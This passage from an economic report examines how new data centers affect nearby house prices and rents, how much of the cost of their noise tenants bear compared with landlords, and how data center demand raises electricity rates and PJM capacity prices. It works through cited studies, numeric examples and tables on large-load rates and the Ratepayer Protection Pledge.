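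The economic gains that might offset a loss are also uncertain. Georgia Tech's summary of Yue and Zeng's research describes the benefits for rural communities as more complicated than those for cities, and Yue asks whether a local economy is equipped to capture them. By contrast, the May version of Bahar and Wright's paper found larger job gains in less populated counties, where total employment rose by 5.6%, than in more populated ones, where it rose by 3.3%. Their revised estimates of total job gains are much smaller, so the earlier comparison is a poor guide.

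Large data centers may also be shifting toward poorer areas. Realtor.com found that ZIP codes with new data centers had above-average incomes from 2020 through 2023, but that large sites opening in 2026 are mostly in ZIP codes with incomes below the national median. The census-tract study described earlier found planned sites in tracts with above-average incomes, but the two analyses use different geographic units and different sets of facilities. If Realtor.com is right, a given percentage loss in home value will often be smaller in dollars but will fall on households with less other wealth.

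Local governments already use the existing studies to answer residents' questions. The City of Linn Valley, Kansas, cites the findings from northern Virginia and Indiana on a public information page, but cautions that neither place is rural Kansas. The caution is justified because northern Virginia had decades of data center development before 2023, and the Indiana study covered only four sites.

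A useful rural study would combine many campuses, but the largest ones won't have five years of sales after their announcement until around 2030.

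## Measuring the effect on rents

Nearly all studies of data centers so far measure sale prices, which show what owners have lost, and leave out rents. A tenant's loss is v − d, where d is the fall in rent. Data on rents are harder to find than data on sale prices because most US counties record home sales publicly, while leases are private contracts.

### Which rent to measure

Researchers can use the rent a landlord asks in a listing, the rent a new tenant agrees to, or the rent that all tenants are paying, including those who moved in years ago. These can differ widely. *Disentangling Rent Index Differences* (Adams, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2023) built separate indexes from a US government survey that records the rents of about 40,000 homes every six months. In the spring of 2022, rents for new tenants were 11.95% higher than a year earlier, while rents for all tenants were 6.73% higher.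 New-tenant rents moved about nine months ahead of the rest, because landlords often leave a sitting tenant's rent unchanged or change it only slightly.

Tenancies in that survey last about three years on average, so the delay matters near a data center. Suppose rents on new leases fall by 7.2% when the site opens, a third of tenants leave each year, and those who stay pay what they would have paid without the data center.

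| Years after opening | Fall in rents on new leases | Fall in the average rent of all tenants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 6.3% |

Both columns are correct. New leases show where pass-through is heading, and the average rent shows how much of the nuisance tenants bear in a given year. A researcher who surveys tenants after one year could wrongly conclude that landlords will never bear more than a third of the cost.

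Swiss law makes the delay longer, because landlords can change a sitting tenant's rent only in line with a reference interest rate and consumer prices. Fahrländer, Gerfin and Lehner (2015), in *The influence of noise on net revenue and values of investment properties*, studied the rents tenants were paying in 65,301 apartments. Rents were about 0.09% lower for each decibel of road noise at night above 45 dB. Most earlier Swiss studies, which used market rents, found reductions of 0.2% to 0.4% per decibel.

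Listings are easier to get than leases, but they cover an unusual set of homes. *House Prices and Rents in the 21st Century* (Loewenstein and Willen, 2023) reports that landlords list just under 12% of US rental properties through a Realtor, and that those homes are newer, larger and more expensive than the average rental. Rents in the listings grow at about the same rate as new-tenant rents in the government survey, so listings are a better guide to rent changes than to rent levels.

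Asking rents can also miss a loss that appears later, in the lease. *Air Pollution and Rent Prices* (Lopez and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) found that in Las Vegas, agreed rents fell as pollution rose, but landlords' initial asking rents did not. A landlord can also offer a free month, which cuts the cost of a one-year lease by 8.3% without changing the advertised rent. Some of the loss never appears in rents because it comes from vacancy. Heavy pollution lengthened the time homes spent on the market by 3.4%, and two extra weeks without a tenant would cost the landlord of a $20,000-a-year house about $770.

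### Comparing leases on the same home

A repeat-rent model compares what the same home rents for at different times. Adapted to a ring comparison, it looks like this:

**log(rent) = home effect + month effect + δ × (near × after) + γ × lease terms + error**

The home effect accounts for everything about a home that stays the same, including features nobody recorded. Only nearby homes with one lease before the data center and another after it contribute directly to δ. Researchers usually drop homes that owners renovated between leases, because renovations also raise rents.

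In the Las Vegas study, which covered 308,082 leases on 138,898 homes, the estimated effect of pollution on rents depended heavily on the method. In a simple comparison, rents were 3.3% lower for each standard deviation increase in fine-particle pollution. Controlling for the month of the lease reduced the difference to 2.1%. Comparing repeated leases on the same home, with controls for the lease terms, reduced it to 0.08%.

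That last figure was too small. Lopez and Tzur-Ilan then used smoke from distant wildfires as an instrument, since wind and rain carry it into the city regardless of how the local economy is doing, and the estimated loss rose to 2.4%. The first estimate was probably lower partly because a busy economy raises both pollution and rents, which hides the damage. Data center construction could cause the same problem by bringing both noise and well-paid tenants.

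Rural sites also have very few leases to compare. At the population density of the planned sites, about 310 homes are within half a mile. If tenants live in a fifth of them and stay for three years, about 21 new leases begin each year. If landlords list 12% of these with a Realtor, a researcher using those listings will see two or three a year.

Apartments provide more rent data because their tenants move more often, but most homes beside a rural campus are houses. Some indexes cover only one kind of home, such as the single-family index in Cotality's *National rent growth cools but pressure remains on renters* (2026), which pairs listings for the same detached house, attached house or condominium. An apartment index mostly reflects rents in the nearest town, where construction workers look for housing, and it can rise while rents for houses near the campus fall. Researchers should estimate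 δ separately for each kind of home.

### From two percentages to a split

With the same comparison for sales and leases, a rough estimate is

**rent pass-through ≈ percentage fall in rent / percentage fall in price**

If prices near a data center fall by 7.2% and rents by 3.6%, pass-through is about 50%.

The ratio can be too low because rent reflects only this year's noise, while a house's price also reflects the noise buyers expect in future years. Suppose the hum costs $1,440 a year now, and buyers expect the campus to expand so that it costs $2,880 a year after five years. The price of the $400,000 house falls by about $51,400, or 12.8%. The rent falls by 7.2%, which fully compensates the tenant, but the ratio of the rent decline to the price decline is only 56%. In Loewenstein and Willen's model, a change in expectations about future prices changes the price-to-rent ratio, while a change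 in housing demand moves prices and rents together.

Upkeep, insurance and taxes distort the ratio too. Suppose they take $6,000 of a $20,000 rent. A $1,000 fall in rent is 5%, but it lowers the landlord's net income from $14,000 to $13,000, or 7.1%, and the price falls in proportion to net income. The ratio is then 70% even though the landlord has borne the whole nuisance. The true correction is smaller, because property taxes usually fall with the value of the house. But a nuisance can also raise the owner's costs. Fahrländer and colleagues found that running costs rose by 0.88% for each decibel of aircraft noise above 50 dB at night.

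The homes people rent may also differ from the ones they buy. Loewenstein and Willen deal with this by splitting the price of an owner-occupied home into three parts:

**owner-occupied price = (owner-occupied price / rental-home price) × (rental-home price / rent) × rent**

Here *rental-home price* means the sale price of a home with a tenant. Suppose that near a data center, owner-occupied homes lose 7% of their value, rental homes lose 5%, and rents fall by 4%. The fall in rents is then 57% of the fall in owner-occupied home prices, but 80% of the fall in rental-home prices. Only the 80% figure compares rents and prices for the same kind of home.

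Even a well-matched ratio may be very imprecise. If rents and prices both fall by 1.5%, each with a margin of error of one percentage point, the ratio could be anything from 20% to 500%.

### Rents near data centers

The direct evidence on data centers comes from Virginia and Texas. Liu found that rents within 1.5 miles fell after a data center was completed, mainly around mid-size and large sites. Near those sites, rents fell by a similar percentage to house prices, which fell 1.3% to 1.8%. For a $400,000 house that rents for $20,000 a year, a 1.5% fall would take $6,000 off the price and $300 off the yearly rent.

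If the estimates are taken at face value, landlords bear most or all of the cost of the nuisance. Liu also argues that the similar falls in rents and home prices point to a local nuisance, because a lasting boom in demand would have raised rents.

Pass-through may be lower than this, because Liu's comparison starts when each data center was completed, while prices near recent sites fell mostly at the announcement. If half of the price drop came before completion, the full drop was about 3%, and a 1.5% fall in rent is 50% pass-through.

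Construction workers could also have pushed up rents near the site during construction. Rents would then fall when the workers left, even if the hum had no effect on them. Comparing rents near the site with those in the control ring, 5 to 10 miles away, removes this effect only if the workers were just as likely to rent in the ring.

### What other nuisances did to rents

Power plants are probably the closest comparison, because they also bring machinery, noise and transmission lines. *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents* (Davis, 2011) used census records to study US neighborhoods where plants opened during the 1990s. House values and rents within two miles of a plant fell by 3% to 7% compared with similar neighborhoods elsewhere, with some evidence of larger losses within one mile and near large plants. Censuses are ten years apart, which gives most existing tenants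 time to move or renegotiate, so this result is close to the long-run split between landlords and tenants. It suggests that landlords eventually bear nearly all of the cost.

Studies disagree about how cleaner air affects rents, but two studies of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, one by Grainger and one by Bento, Freedman and Lang, both found that rents rose by about half as much as house prices. Differences in income seem to explain little of this gap, which barely changed when Grainger compared renters and owners with similar incomes.

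Sullivan found equal rises in Los Angeles and attributes part of the disagreement to how earlier studies measured exposure. They counted everyone within some distance of a polluter or a monitor as exposed, although most pollution travels downwind. Sullivan used a weather-based model that predicts pollution on a grid of points 100 meters apart. With this model, the estimated effects on house prices were about ten times as large as those from the usual methods.

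Poor measurement doesn't change the ratio, though, if it shrinks the rent and price estimates by the same proportion. It distorts the ratio when renters and owners live in different parts of the circle, for example if most of the rental homes are upwind. The same problem would arise near a data center if the apartments were behind a ridge and the houses faced the fans.

When wildfire smoke raised pollution in Las Vegas, property prices fell more than three times as much as rents. The 2.4% fall in rent cost the landlord about $372 a year, equivalent to up to $7,000 of the property's value. Smoke is temporary, so in theory it should lower prices less than rents, but buyers may have treated it as a sign of worse years to come.

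Lopez and Tzur-Ilan instead favor the explanation that renters mind the pollution less because they are younger. Rents reacted more in communities reserved for people over 55, and more in years when tenants were older on average. Tenants on short leases reacted about as much as those on long ones, so length of stay doesn't seem to explain the gap.

How much tenants lose depends on whether that explanation is right. If tenants mind smoke as much as buyers do and rents fall by a third as much as prices, tenants bear two-thirds of the cost. If they mind it only a third as much, the same drop in rent fully compensates them. Rents and prices alone can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by asking tenants what they would pay for quiet or by using records of how often they move out.

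The best direct comparison for noise comes from Barcelona. *The Price of Silence* (Magagnoli and Tassinari, 2025) compares listed apartments on the same city block that face streets with different noise levels. Blocks in the Eixample district are about 120 meters square, so these apartments share shops, schools and transport. Ten more decibels lowered sale prices by 3.4% and rents by 2%, or about €16,500 on the average apartment for sale and €27 a month on the average rental. Apartments facing the inner courtyard showed no such loss, which is good evidence that street noise was the cause.

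Magagnoli and Tassinari think rents fell less mainly because of a shortage of rental housing. Renters also inspect homes less carefully than buyers and have different priorities. More apartments came up for rent on the louder streets, which suggests that tenants were leaving sooner. The 2% discount doesn't measure the burden of those moves on tenants.

The Swiss evidence is less consistent. One earlier Swiss study of aircraft noise found that rental buildings lost around 1.5% of their value per decibel, about five times the loss in apartment rents that other studies had found. Fahrländer and colleagues measured both in a single dataset and found that values fell by less than the changes in rents and costs implied. They suggest tenancy law as the reason. Tenants leave noisy buildings sooner, so when market rents are rising, landlords can raise rents to the market level more often. Road noise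 lowered rents most in rich municipalities, by 0.33% per decibel, and had no clear effect in big cities, which is a further sign that estimates from noisy cities may understate the loss in quiet places.

The last column below applies each ratio to a nuisance worth $1,440 a year, assuming that tenants mind it as much as buyers do.

| Study | Source of the change | Rent change as a share of price change | Cost left with the tenant |
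|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Mid-size and large data centers | About 100% | About $0 |
| Davis | New power plants | About 100% | About $0 |
| Sullivan | Cleaner air in Los Angeles | About 100% | About $0 |
| Magagnoli and Tassinari | Street noise in Barcelona | 59% | $590 |
| Grainger | Cleaner air across the US | About 50% | $720 |
| Lopez and Tzur-Ilan | Wildfire smoke in Las Vegas | Under 33% | Over $960 |

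Pass-through of 50% to 100% seems the most reasonable range for a finished data center. The Las Vegas figure deserves less weight because smoke is intermittent and affects a whole city, so tenants can't avoid it by moving three miles. The estimates from the two studies of new industrial facilities are at the top of the range, but tenants bear more of the cost in the early years, before leases turn over.

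### Renters who move away

Changes in rent also affect who lives nearby. Davis found that neighborhoods near new power plants ended up with lower average incomes, less education and a smaller share of owner-occupiers. The changes were modest, and they fit the idea that people who mind a nuisance less, or need cheaper housing more, replace those who leave.

Cleaner air drove 9% of low-income households, which Sullivan defines as those with incomes below $30,000, out of parts of Los Angeles. Richer households moved in, but too few to replace them, so the neighborhoods lost population. Few of the low-income households owned their homes, so most also missed the gain in property values. Other studies of air pollution, including the one by Bento and colleagues, found no change in who lived nearby.

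Most rent data track homes, so they can't show what happened to people who moved out. Lopez and Tzur-Ilan instead used anonymous credit records that track 5% of US consumers with a credit file, including their changes of address. Researchers could use the same records to see where tenants went after a data center opened and whether they moved somewhere cheaper. The records don't identify renters directly, so Lopez and Tzur-Ilan counted people as owners if they had a mortgage and had stayed at one address for over three years. This method misses owners who have paid off their mortgages.

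### When construction pushes rents up

Rents can rise sharply while a data center is under construction. The clearest case is Abilene, a Texas city of more than 100,000 people, where Oracle, OpenAI and other companies are building the Stargate campus. Oracle representatives say the project created 9,000 construction jobs and will support 1,000 long-term ones (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026).

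These estimates all show a large increase in Abilene's rents, but they vary widely. Apartment asking rents rose by 14% in a year and by 23% after the Stargate announcement, according to CoStar's *Abilene, Texas, posts second-fastest apartment rent growth in US* (2026). *How AI data centers are quiet competitors in the housing market* (2026), a podcast from the property data company Cotality, puts the increase at up to 33% in one year. Hunt and colleagues cite a Zillow average of almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50%. Six months earlier, Chow's *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (2026) cited a Zillow average of $2,395, up $1,000 (about 72%) in a year.

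A change in the mix of homes listed could explain much of the gap, if the Zillow figures are simple averages of listed rents. Suppose last year's listings were eight apartments at $1,000 and two houses at $2,000, for an average of $1,200. This year there are four apartments and six houses, and every rent is 14% higher. The average is now $1,824, an increase of 52%. CoStar's figure is probably the better guide to how much the rent on a typical apartment changed, though it leaves out rented houses.

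Stargate isn't the only cause of Abilene's rising rents. The city was already short of about 5,600 homes, according to the head of its housing authority, and it has three universities and an Air Force base whose mission is set to expand. But rents were not rising like this across Texas. In January, single-family rents were 1.0% lower than a year earlier in Dallas and 0.2% lower in Houston, by Cotality's index. *Data center development triggers a major shift in Abilene, Texas’ multifamily market* (Linares, 2026) reported that Abilene's apartment vacancies were the lowest in the state by March.

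Low-income tenants have been hit hardest. Chow reports that the housing authority used to place 80% of voucher holders within 90 days, but by February the share was closer to 50%. A local shelter has taken in families who lost their homes to eviction or higher rents. One tenant told Hunt and colleagues that a landlord had declined to renew the lease to turn the house into a $7,000-a-month short-term rental. The tenant now avoids asking for repairs for fear of losing the next lease, a harm that rent indexes don't measure.

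Data center construction can also slow the supply of new homes. Pro Builder's *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply* (2026) reports that data center companies are far outbidding home builders for land in many markets. They also compete for electricians. Osmonbekov's *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (2026) reports that in states where data center construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is growing faster than pay in homebuilding. An Abilene builder told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish.

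It's unclear how much of the housing demand will last. Cotality's head of data science expects frequent hardware replacement to keep some of the workforce in town. But the 1,000 permanent jobs are a ninth of the number of construction jobs, and *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) found that rural economies gain almost no jobs. In most rural places, the extra demand should therefore end soon after construction does.

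House-price studies will mostly miss a temporary rise in rents. Suppose the rent on the house that rents for $20,000 a year rises by 14%, or $2,800 a year, for the three years of construction. At a 5% discount rate, the increase is worth about $7,600 to the landlord and adds only 1.9% to the house's price. A tenant who stays for all three years loses the same $7,600. With 50% pass-through, the hum costs that tenant $720 a year, so at the same discount rate it would have to last more than 15 years to cost as much as the rent increase.

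## Tracing costs through electricity bills

Households far from a data center can end up paying part of the cost of supplying it with power. Who pays depends on how regulators set rates, how markets price scarce power, and whether leases make tenants or landlords responsible for utility bills.

### From a data center to a utility's costs

A data center needs electricity every hour, enough power plants to meet peak demand, and lines and substations to deliver the power. In some states, one utility owns both the plants and the lines. In others, such as New Jersey, suppliers buy power through wholesale markets run by the grid operator PJM, deliver it over the local utility's lines and recover the cost from their customers. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the state's customers as "directly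 and fully exposed" to those markets.

One of the markets is for *capacity*, a power plant's commitment to be available when PJM needs it. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and buys enough capacity at auction, normally three years ahead. Every winning plant is paid the same price. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to $325.00 for the year starting in June 2028, and it would have risen further without a temporary cap. For a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity, this increase raises the yearly cost from $21 to $237.

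### From costs to rates

For the equipment a utility owns, a state regulator sets its allowed revenue, the total it may collect from customers in a year:

**allowed revenue = running costs + taxes + depreciation + rate of return × investment not yet paid off**

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion to serve a data center, recovers that cost evenly over 40 years and earns a 7% return on the unrecovered balance. In the first year, it collects $190 million before taxes and running costs, made up of $50 million in depreciation and $140 million in return. After 20 years, it has recovered half the investment and collects $120 million a year. New equipment therefore costs customers most in its early years, when the data center may still be installing its computers.

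The regulator then divides the allowed revenue among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. It aims to charge each class what it costs to serve, but most lines and plants serve everyone, so it needs a rule for dividing their costs. Two common rules divide them by each class's share of electricity sold or by its share of peak demand.

How a regulator divides a utility's costs among customers can greatly change what a data center pays, because a data center runs day and night. Suppose a utity has to collect $1.3 billion and sells 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, of which the data center uses 2. If the regulator divides the cost in proportion to electricity use, the data center pays a sixth of it, or $217 million. But using 2 TWh a year at a steady rate means drawing about 228 megawatts. If everyone else draws 2,000 megawatts at the peak, dividing the cost in proportion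 to peak demand gives the data center about a tenth of it, or $133 million. Other customers then pay about $83 million more than they would if the cost were divided by electricity use.

The rate for each class is roughly its share of the allowed revenue divided by the electricity it buys. A household's bill is that rate times its use, usually plus a fixed monthly charge. Rates change only when a regulator approves new ones, so the cost of a power line can take years to show up in bills.

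### One utility worked through

Take a utility that recovers $1 billion of fixed costs from 10 TWh of sales, leaving fuel aside. The average rate is 10 cents per kWh. A data center arrives and buys another 2 TWh a year. If everyone pays the same average rate, then

**new rate = ($1 billion + added cost) / 12 TWh**

The rate stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $200 million, because that is 10 cents for each of the data center's 2 billion kWh. Existing customers' rates fall if the data center costs less than that to serve and rise if it costs more.

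| Added cost | Average rate for everyone | Yearly change for a household using 10,000 kWh | Data center's rate if it pays exactly its added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 9.58 cents | −$42 | 7.5 cents |
| $200 million | 10.00 cents | $0 | 10 cents |
| $300 million | 10.83 cents | +$83 | 15 cents |

In the last column, the data center has its own rate and everyone else keeps paying 10 cents per kWh. That protects households from the $83 increase but removes the $42 saving in the cheaper case. A regulator can also set a rate in between. If the data center costs $150 million to serve and pays 9 cents per kWh, its bill is $180 million. The extra $30 million lowers everyone else's rate to 9.7 cents and saves the household $30 a year.

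These calculations assume the data center uses the power it asked for. If the utility still spends the $300 million a year but the data center buys only 1 TWh, the average rate is 11.82 cents and the household pays $182 more. If the data center never opens, the rate is 13 cents and the household pays $300 more.

### Who pays the bill at home

An owner-occupier pays the $83 directly. In a rented home, it depends at first on the lease.

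| Home | Who pays at first | Who probably pays after leases renew |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-occupied | Owner | Owner |
| Rented, tenant has a meter | Tenant | Mostly the tenant |
| Rented, utilities included | Landlord | Mostly the tenant, through higher rent |

Tenants who pay their own electricity bills can't avoid the increase by moving nearby, so their rents are unlikely to fall much. A landlord who includes electricity in the rent absorbs the increase until the lease ends. The landlord can then probably raise the rent by $83, because tenants compare the full cost of each home, and homes with their own meters now cost that much more. Rent control can delay the rent increase.

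The cost of noise usually passes the other way, from tenant to landlord, so an analyst who treats the two costs alike will assign the electricity cost to the wrong person in many rentals.

### What happened to prices through 2024

For most of the past decade, data centers do not seem to have raised household electricity rates much, and they may have lowered them. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compares the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024 and estimates that 10% more data center capacity lowered the average residential price by about 0.4%.

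They explain the fall in much the same way as the $150 million case above. They roughly estimate that wholesale power in the Northeast cost about 4 cents per kWh in the mid-2010s, and that the fixed cost of a new gas plant adds a little under 4 cents, even after a recent 60% rise in construction costs. Customers in the region were paying more than 10 cents on average, so new demand could bring in more than it cost to supply. This estimate leaves out new power lines, but they also found that utilities' spending on lines rises more slowly than their sales.

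Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers look better for rates than they are. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway in each state under a 1947 plan for the interstate system as an instrument. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers are built near the cables. They assume that, after controlling for population and economic output, the old plan is related to today's electricity prices only through data centers.

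The instrument predicts data center growth only weakly. Its F-statistic, which measures the strength of the prediction, is 7.9, below the minimum of 10 that researchers commonly look for. With a method that allows for a weak instrument, doubling capacity is estimated to lower prices by between 1.4% and 12.1%.

A 1947 plan also can't change from year to year, so the study compares states with others in the same region instead of following each state over time. California, Texas, Florida and New York are each their own region, so the instrument provides almost no information about them. Virginia shares its region only with North and South Carolina.

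The other estimates in the study are closer to zero. Without the instrument, a comparison within states shows a fall less than a tenth as large. A version based on year-to-year changes shows no effect, which Watten and colleagues take as a sign that prices respond slowly. From 2019 to 2024, when data centers grew fastest, the estimated effect was half as large as over the whole decade. They calculate that data centers lowered the average household's rate by 6% in those five years, but they use the whole-decade estimate. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 gives a little under 3%. The study is better evidence against a large increase in rates than for a decrease.

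Alvarez and colleagues found the opposite effect in the May version of their county study, where data center growth raised electricity prices over every period they examined. But when they compared counties only within the same state, the estimate for 1995 to 2020 fell from 0.009 to 0.001 and was no longer statistically significant.

That change may have occurred because data centers grew in states where prices were rising for other reasons, or because they raised prices across whole states, which a comparison within a state can't detect. The prices are also averages across all customers, including the data centers. If a data center pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in a county where households pay 14, the county's average falls even though no household's rate has changed.

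The size of the estimate is also unclear. If the numbers are percentages, the average county's electricity price rose by only 3.8% in 25 years, while US prices actually rose by about half. The numbers make more sense as dollars per kWh, in which case the larger estimate means that doubling a county's data center revenue adds about 0.6 cents per kWh to the price, rather than 0.6%.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) describes a study of household electricity bills in ZIP codes across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. In a simple comparison, monthly bills were $2.09 higher where a data center had opened, on an average bill of about $164. Among places with similar bills before a data center opened, the difference was $0.90 and not statistically significant.

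Comparing ZIP codes is a poor test because a utility charges the same rates across its whole territory. When bills are grouped by utility, the estimated effect is an increase of $0.35 a month if every utility counts equally and a decrease of $2.00 a month if every household does. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Some bills were higher four to five years after a data center opened, but this pattern was not clear at the utility level.

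All three studies compare places with one another, so they miss much of any cost the places share, such as a higher price for capacity across PJM. Watten and colleagues looked for effects from neighboring states, but their instrument was far too weak for that test. The studies also end by 2024, before the first big jump in PJM's capacity price reached customers in June 2025.

### What changed in the PJM market

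Adjusted for inflation, average US electricity rates were flat from 2021 to 2024. In 2025, they rose by 2.5%, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Storrow (2026), *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills in New Jersey were roughly 17% to 20% higher than in 2024, and they attribute the increase partly to capacity prices.

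The clearest figures on data centers' share of capacity charges come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest capacity auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion (46.2%) to them.

Data centers won't pay all of that themselves, because they have raised the price for everyone. When new demand pushes up a market price,

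**increase in total payments = new demand × new price + old demand × rise in price**

A data center can pay the full market price for everything it uses and still leave other customers worse off. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt-day, and data centers that need another 10,000 megawatts raise the price to $150. The data centers pay $1.5 million a day for their own capacity. Existing customers pay $5 million a day more for the same capacity as before, and that extra money goes to the owners of plants that were already there.

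*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models US power plants hour by hour with and without data centers. It estimates that by 2025, data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. Roughly half of the extra money paid to power plants was a transfer to plants that could already produce power for less than the market price. Trade between regions also spread the price increase to places with few data centers.

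If wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, a 6.9% increase in wholesale prices adds around 3.5% to a household's rate. Spreading the cost of power lines over more sales could offset some or all of that, so wholesale prices could have risen even if Watten and colleagues are right that retail prices fell.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to $114.50. Utility Dive (2026) reports a later estimate from the monitor of $10.48 for the year through July. If suppliers passed all of that on, a household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $105 more a year. Both estimates cover only capacity costs. Energy prices rose by $23 per megawatt-hour between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, compared with $13 for capacity, but the monitor has not estimated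 how much of the energy increase is due to data centers.

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of capacity costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones that didn't exist yet, Utility Dive reported. Customers will start paying those charges in June 2027. If some of the projects are never built, households will have paid for unneeded capacity.

That risk has led to a dispute over the next auction. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to postpone its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

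Some analysts mostly blame PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, argue that errors in PJM's grid model cost residents of its region $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own grid model. A study by the consultancy E3, funded by an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, attributes around half of the recent increase in capacity costs to growing demand, including from data centers. According to Energy Central's *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?*, the other causes E3 identified were plant retirements, changes to the market's rules and other limits on supply.

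These explanations overlap. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can raise prices sharply, and so can a small error in PJM's estimate of how much capacity it needs. Removing either cause might prevent most of the price increase, so the shares that analysts assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%. An industry-funded study that attributes around half of the increase to demand growth is still useful evidence that the monitor's figures are not wildly wrong.

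### Forecasts for a tighter grid

The savings that Watten and colleagues found depend on utilities being able to build new capacity cheaply. They warn that shortages could reverse the result. Gas turbines are on back order, transformers are hard to get, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and the federal government has held up approvals for wind and solar projects. PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2027 left it with a reserve of 14.4%, below its 20% target. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to surging data center demand and supply-chain problems.

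Most forecasts that account for this tighter supply predict higher prices. In their preferred scenario, Kay, Reaser and Taylor expect data centers to raise wholesale prices by 12.3% nationally by 2028. That would add about 6% to retail rates if nothing else changed.

*Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, Dallas Fed, March 2026) forecasts that data centers will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual US inflation in 2030. Because electricity is only 1.27% of consumer spending, this implies an increase in retail electricity prices of very roughly 3% to 10%.

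The range is wide because nobody knows how many proposed data centers companies will build. Developers often apply in several places for one project. The higher estimate assumes that 60% of the proposed capacity connects to the grid, and the lower one assumes 30%. If all the proposed capacity connected and ran at full power, inflation would rise by 1.02 points, which Kay, Kilian and Taylor consider highly implausible. Slower growth in solar and wind power could nearly double the higher estimate. Their model leaves out the cost of new lines, which would raise rates, and the savings from spreading existing costs over more sales, which would lower them.

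JLARC projects an extra $14 to $37 a month in Virginia by 2040, or $168 to $444 a year. The forecast assumes the state gains many data centers that are much larger. The increase is not inevitable, because it depends partly on whether regulators change how they divide costs, as the New Jersey State Policy Lab points out.

The table separates estimates of what has already happened from forecasts.

| Source | Period | Measure | Effect of data centers |
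|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimates of past effects** | | | |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | Household rates, by state | −0.4% for each 10% more capacity |
| Alvarez and colleagues | 1995–2020 | Average price for all customers, by county | Increase, but none within states |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | 2014–2024 | Household bills, by utility | No clear effect |
| Kay, Reaser and Taylor | By 2025 | Modeled wholesale price, US | +6.9% |
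| Monitoring Analytics | First half of 2026 | Wholesale cost in PJM, through capacity only | +$11.11 per megawatt-hour |
| **Forecasts** | | | |
| Kay, Reaser and Taylor | 2028 | Modeled wholesale price, US | +12.3% |
| Kay, Kilian and Taylor | 2030 | Annual US inflation | +0.04 to 0.13 points |
| JLARC | 2040 | Monthly bill for a typical Dominion customer | +$14 to $37 |

The estimates for the years through 2024 are of little help in judging the forecasts, because the grid then had spare capacity and the data centers were smaller. The forecasts are also uncertain. Prices rise if demand grows faster than supply, but they can also rise if utilities build for demand that never comes. In Rogelberg (2026), *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, Watten describes the second case as spreading fixed costs "amongst fewer people."

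### Special rates and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Many of these risks come from building for one very large customer whose plans may change. States and utilities are responding with *large-load rates*, special terms for customers above a certain size. The terms can include:

- payment in advance for the lines and substations that connect the site
- a deposit, which the utility keeps if the project falls through
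- a minimum bill, which the customer owes even if it uses less power than planned
- a long contract, with a fee for leaving early

Watten and colleagues name Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts. Lahvis and colleagues say that a law New Jersey passed in 2026 will start to shift costs and risks onto data centers.

A minimum bill solves the problem in the earlier example, where a data center bought only half the power it had asked for and a household paid $182 more. If the data center owes $300 million a year however much power it uses, everyone else still pays 10 cents.

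The length of a data center's contract matters as much as the minimum payment. A utility that spreads a $2 billion investment evenly over 40 years still has $1.25 billion to recover after 15 years. If the contract ends then and the company leaves, other customers will have to pay the rest unless the utility finds a new user for the equipment or has charged an exit fee.

Large-load rates work best for costs that a utility can trace to one customer, such as the cost of a substation next to the site. They do much less about higher regional market prices, where a data center in one state raises costs for utility customers in another.

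The Ratepayer Protection Pledge has the same weakness. On March 4, 2026, seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise in PJM under its current rules. Data centers there buy capacity in the same auction as everyone else, so their demand raises the price for all customers even if they pay their own bills in full.

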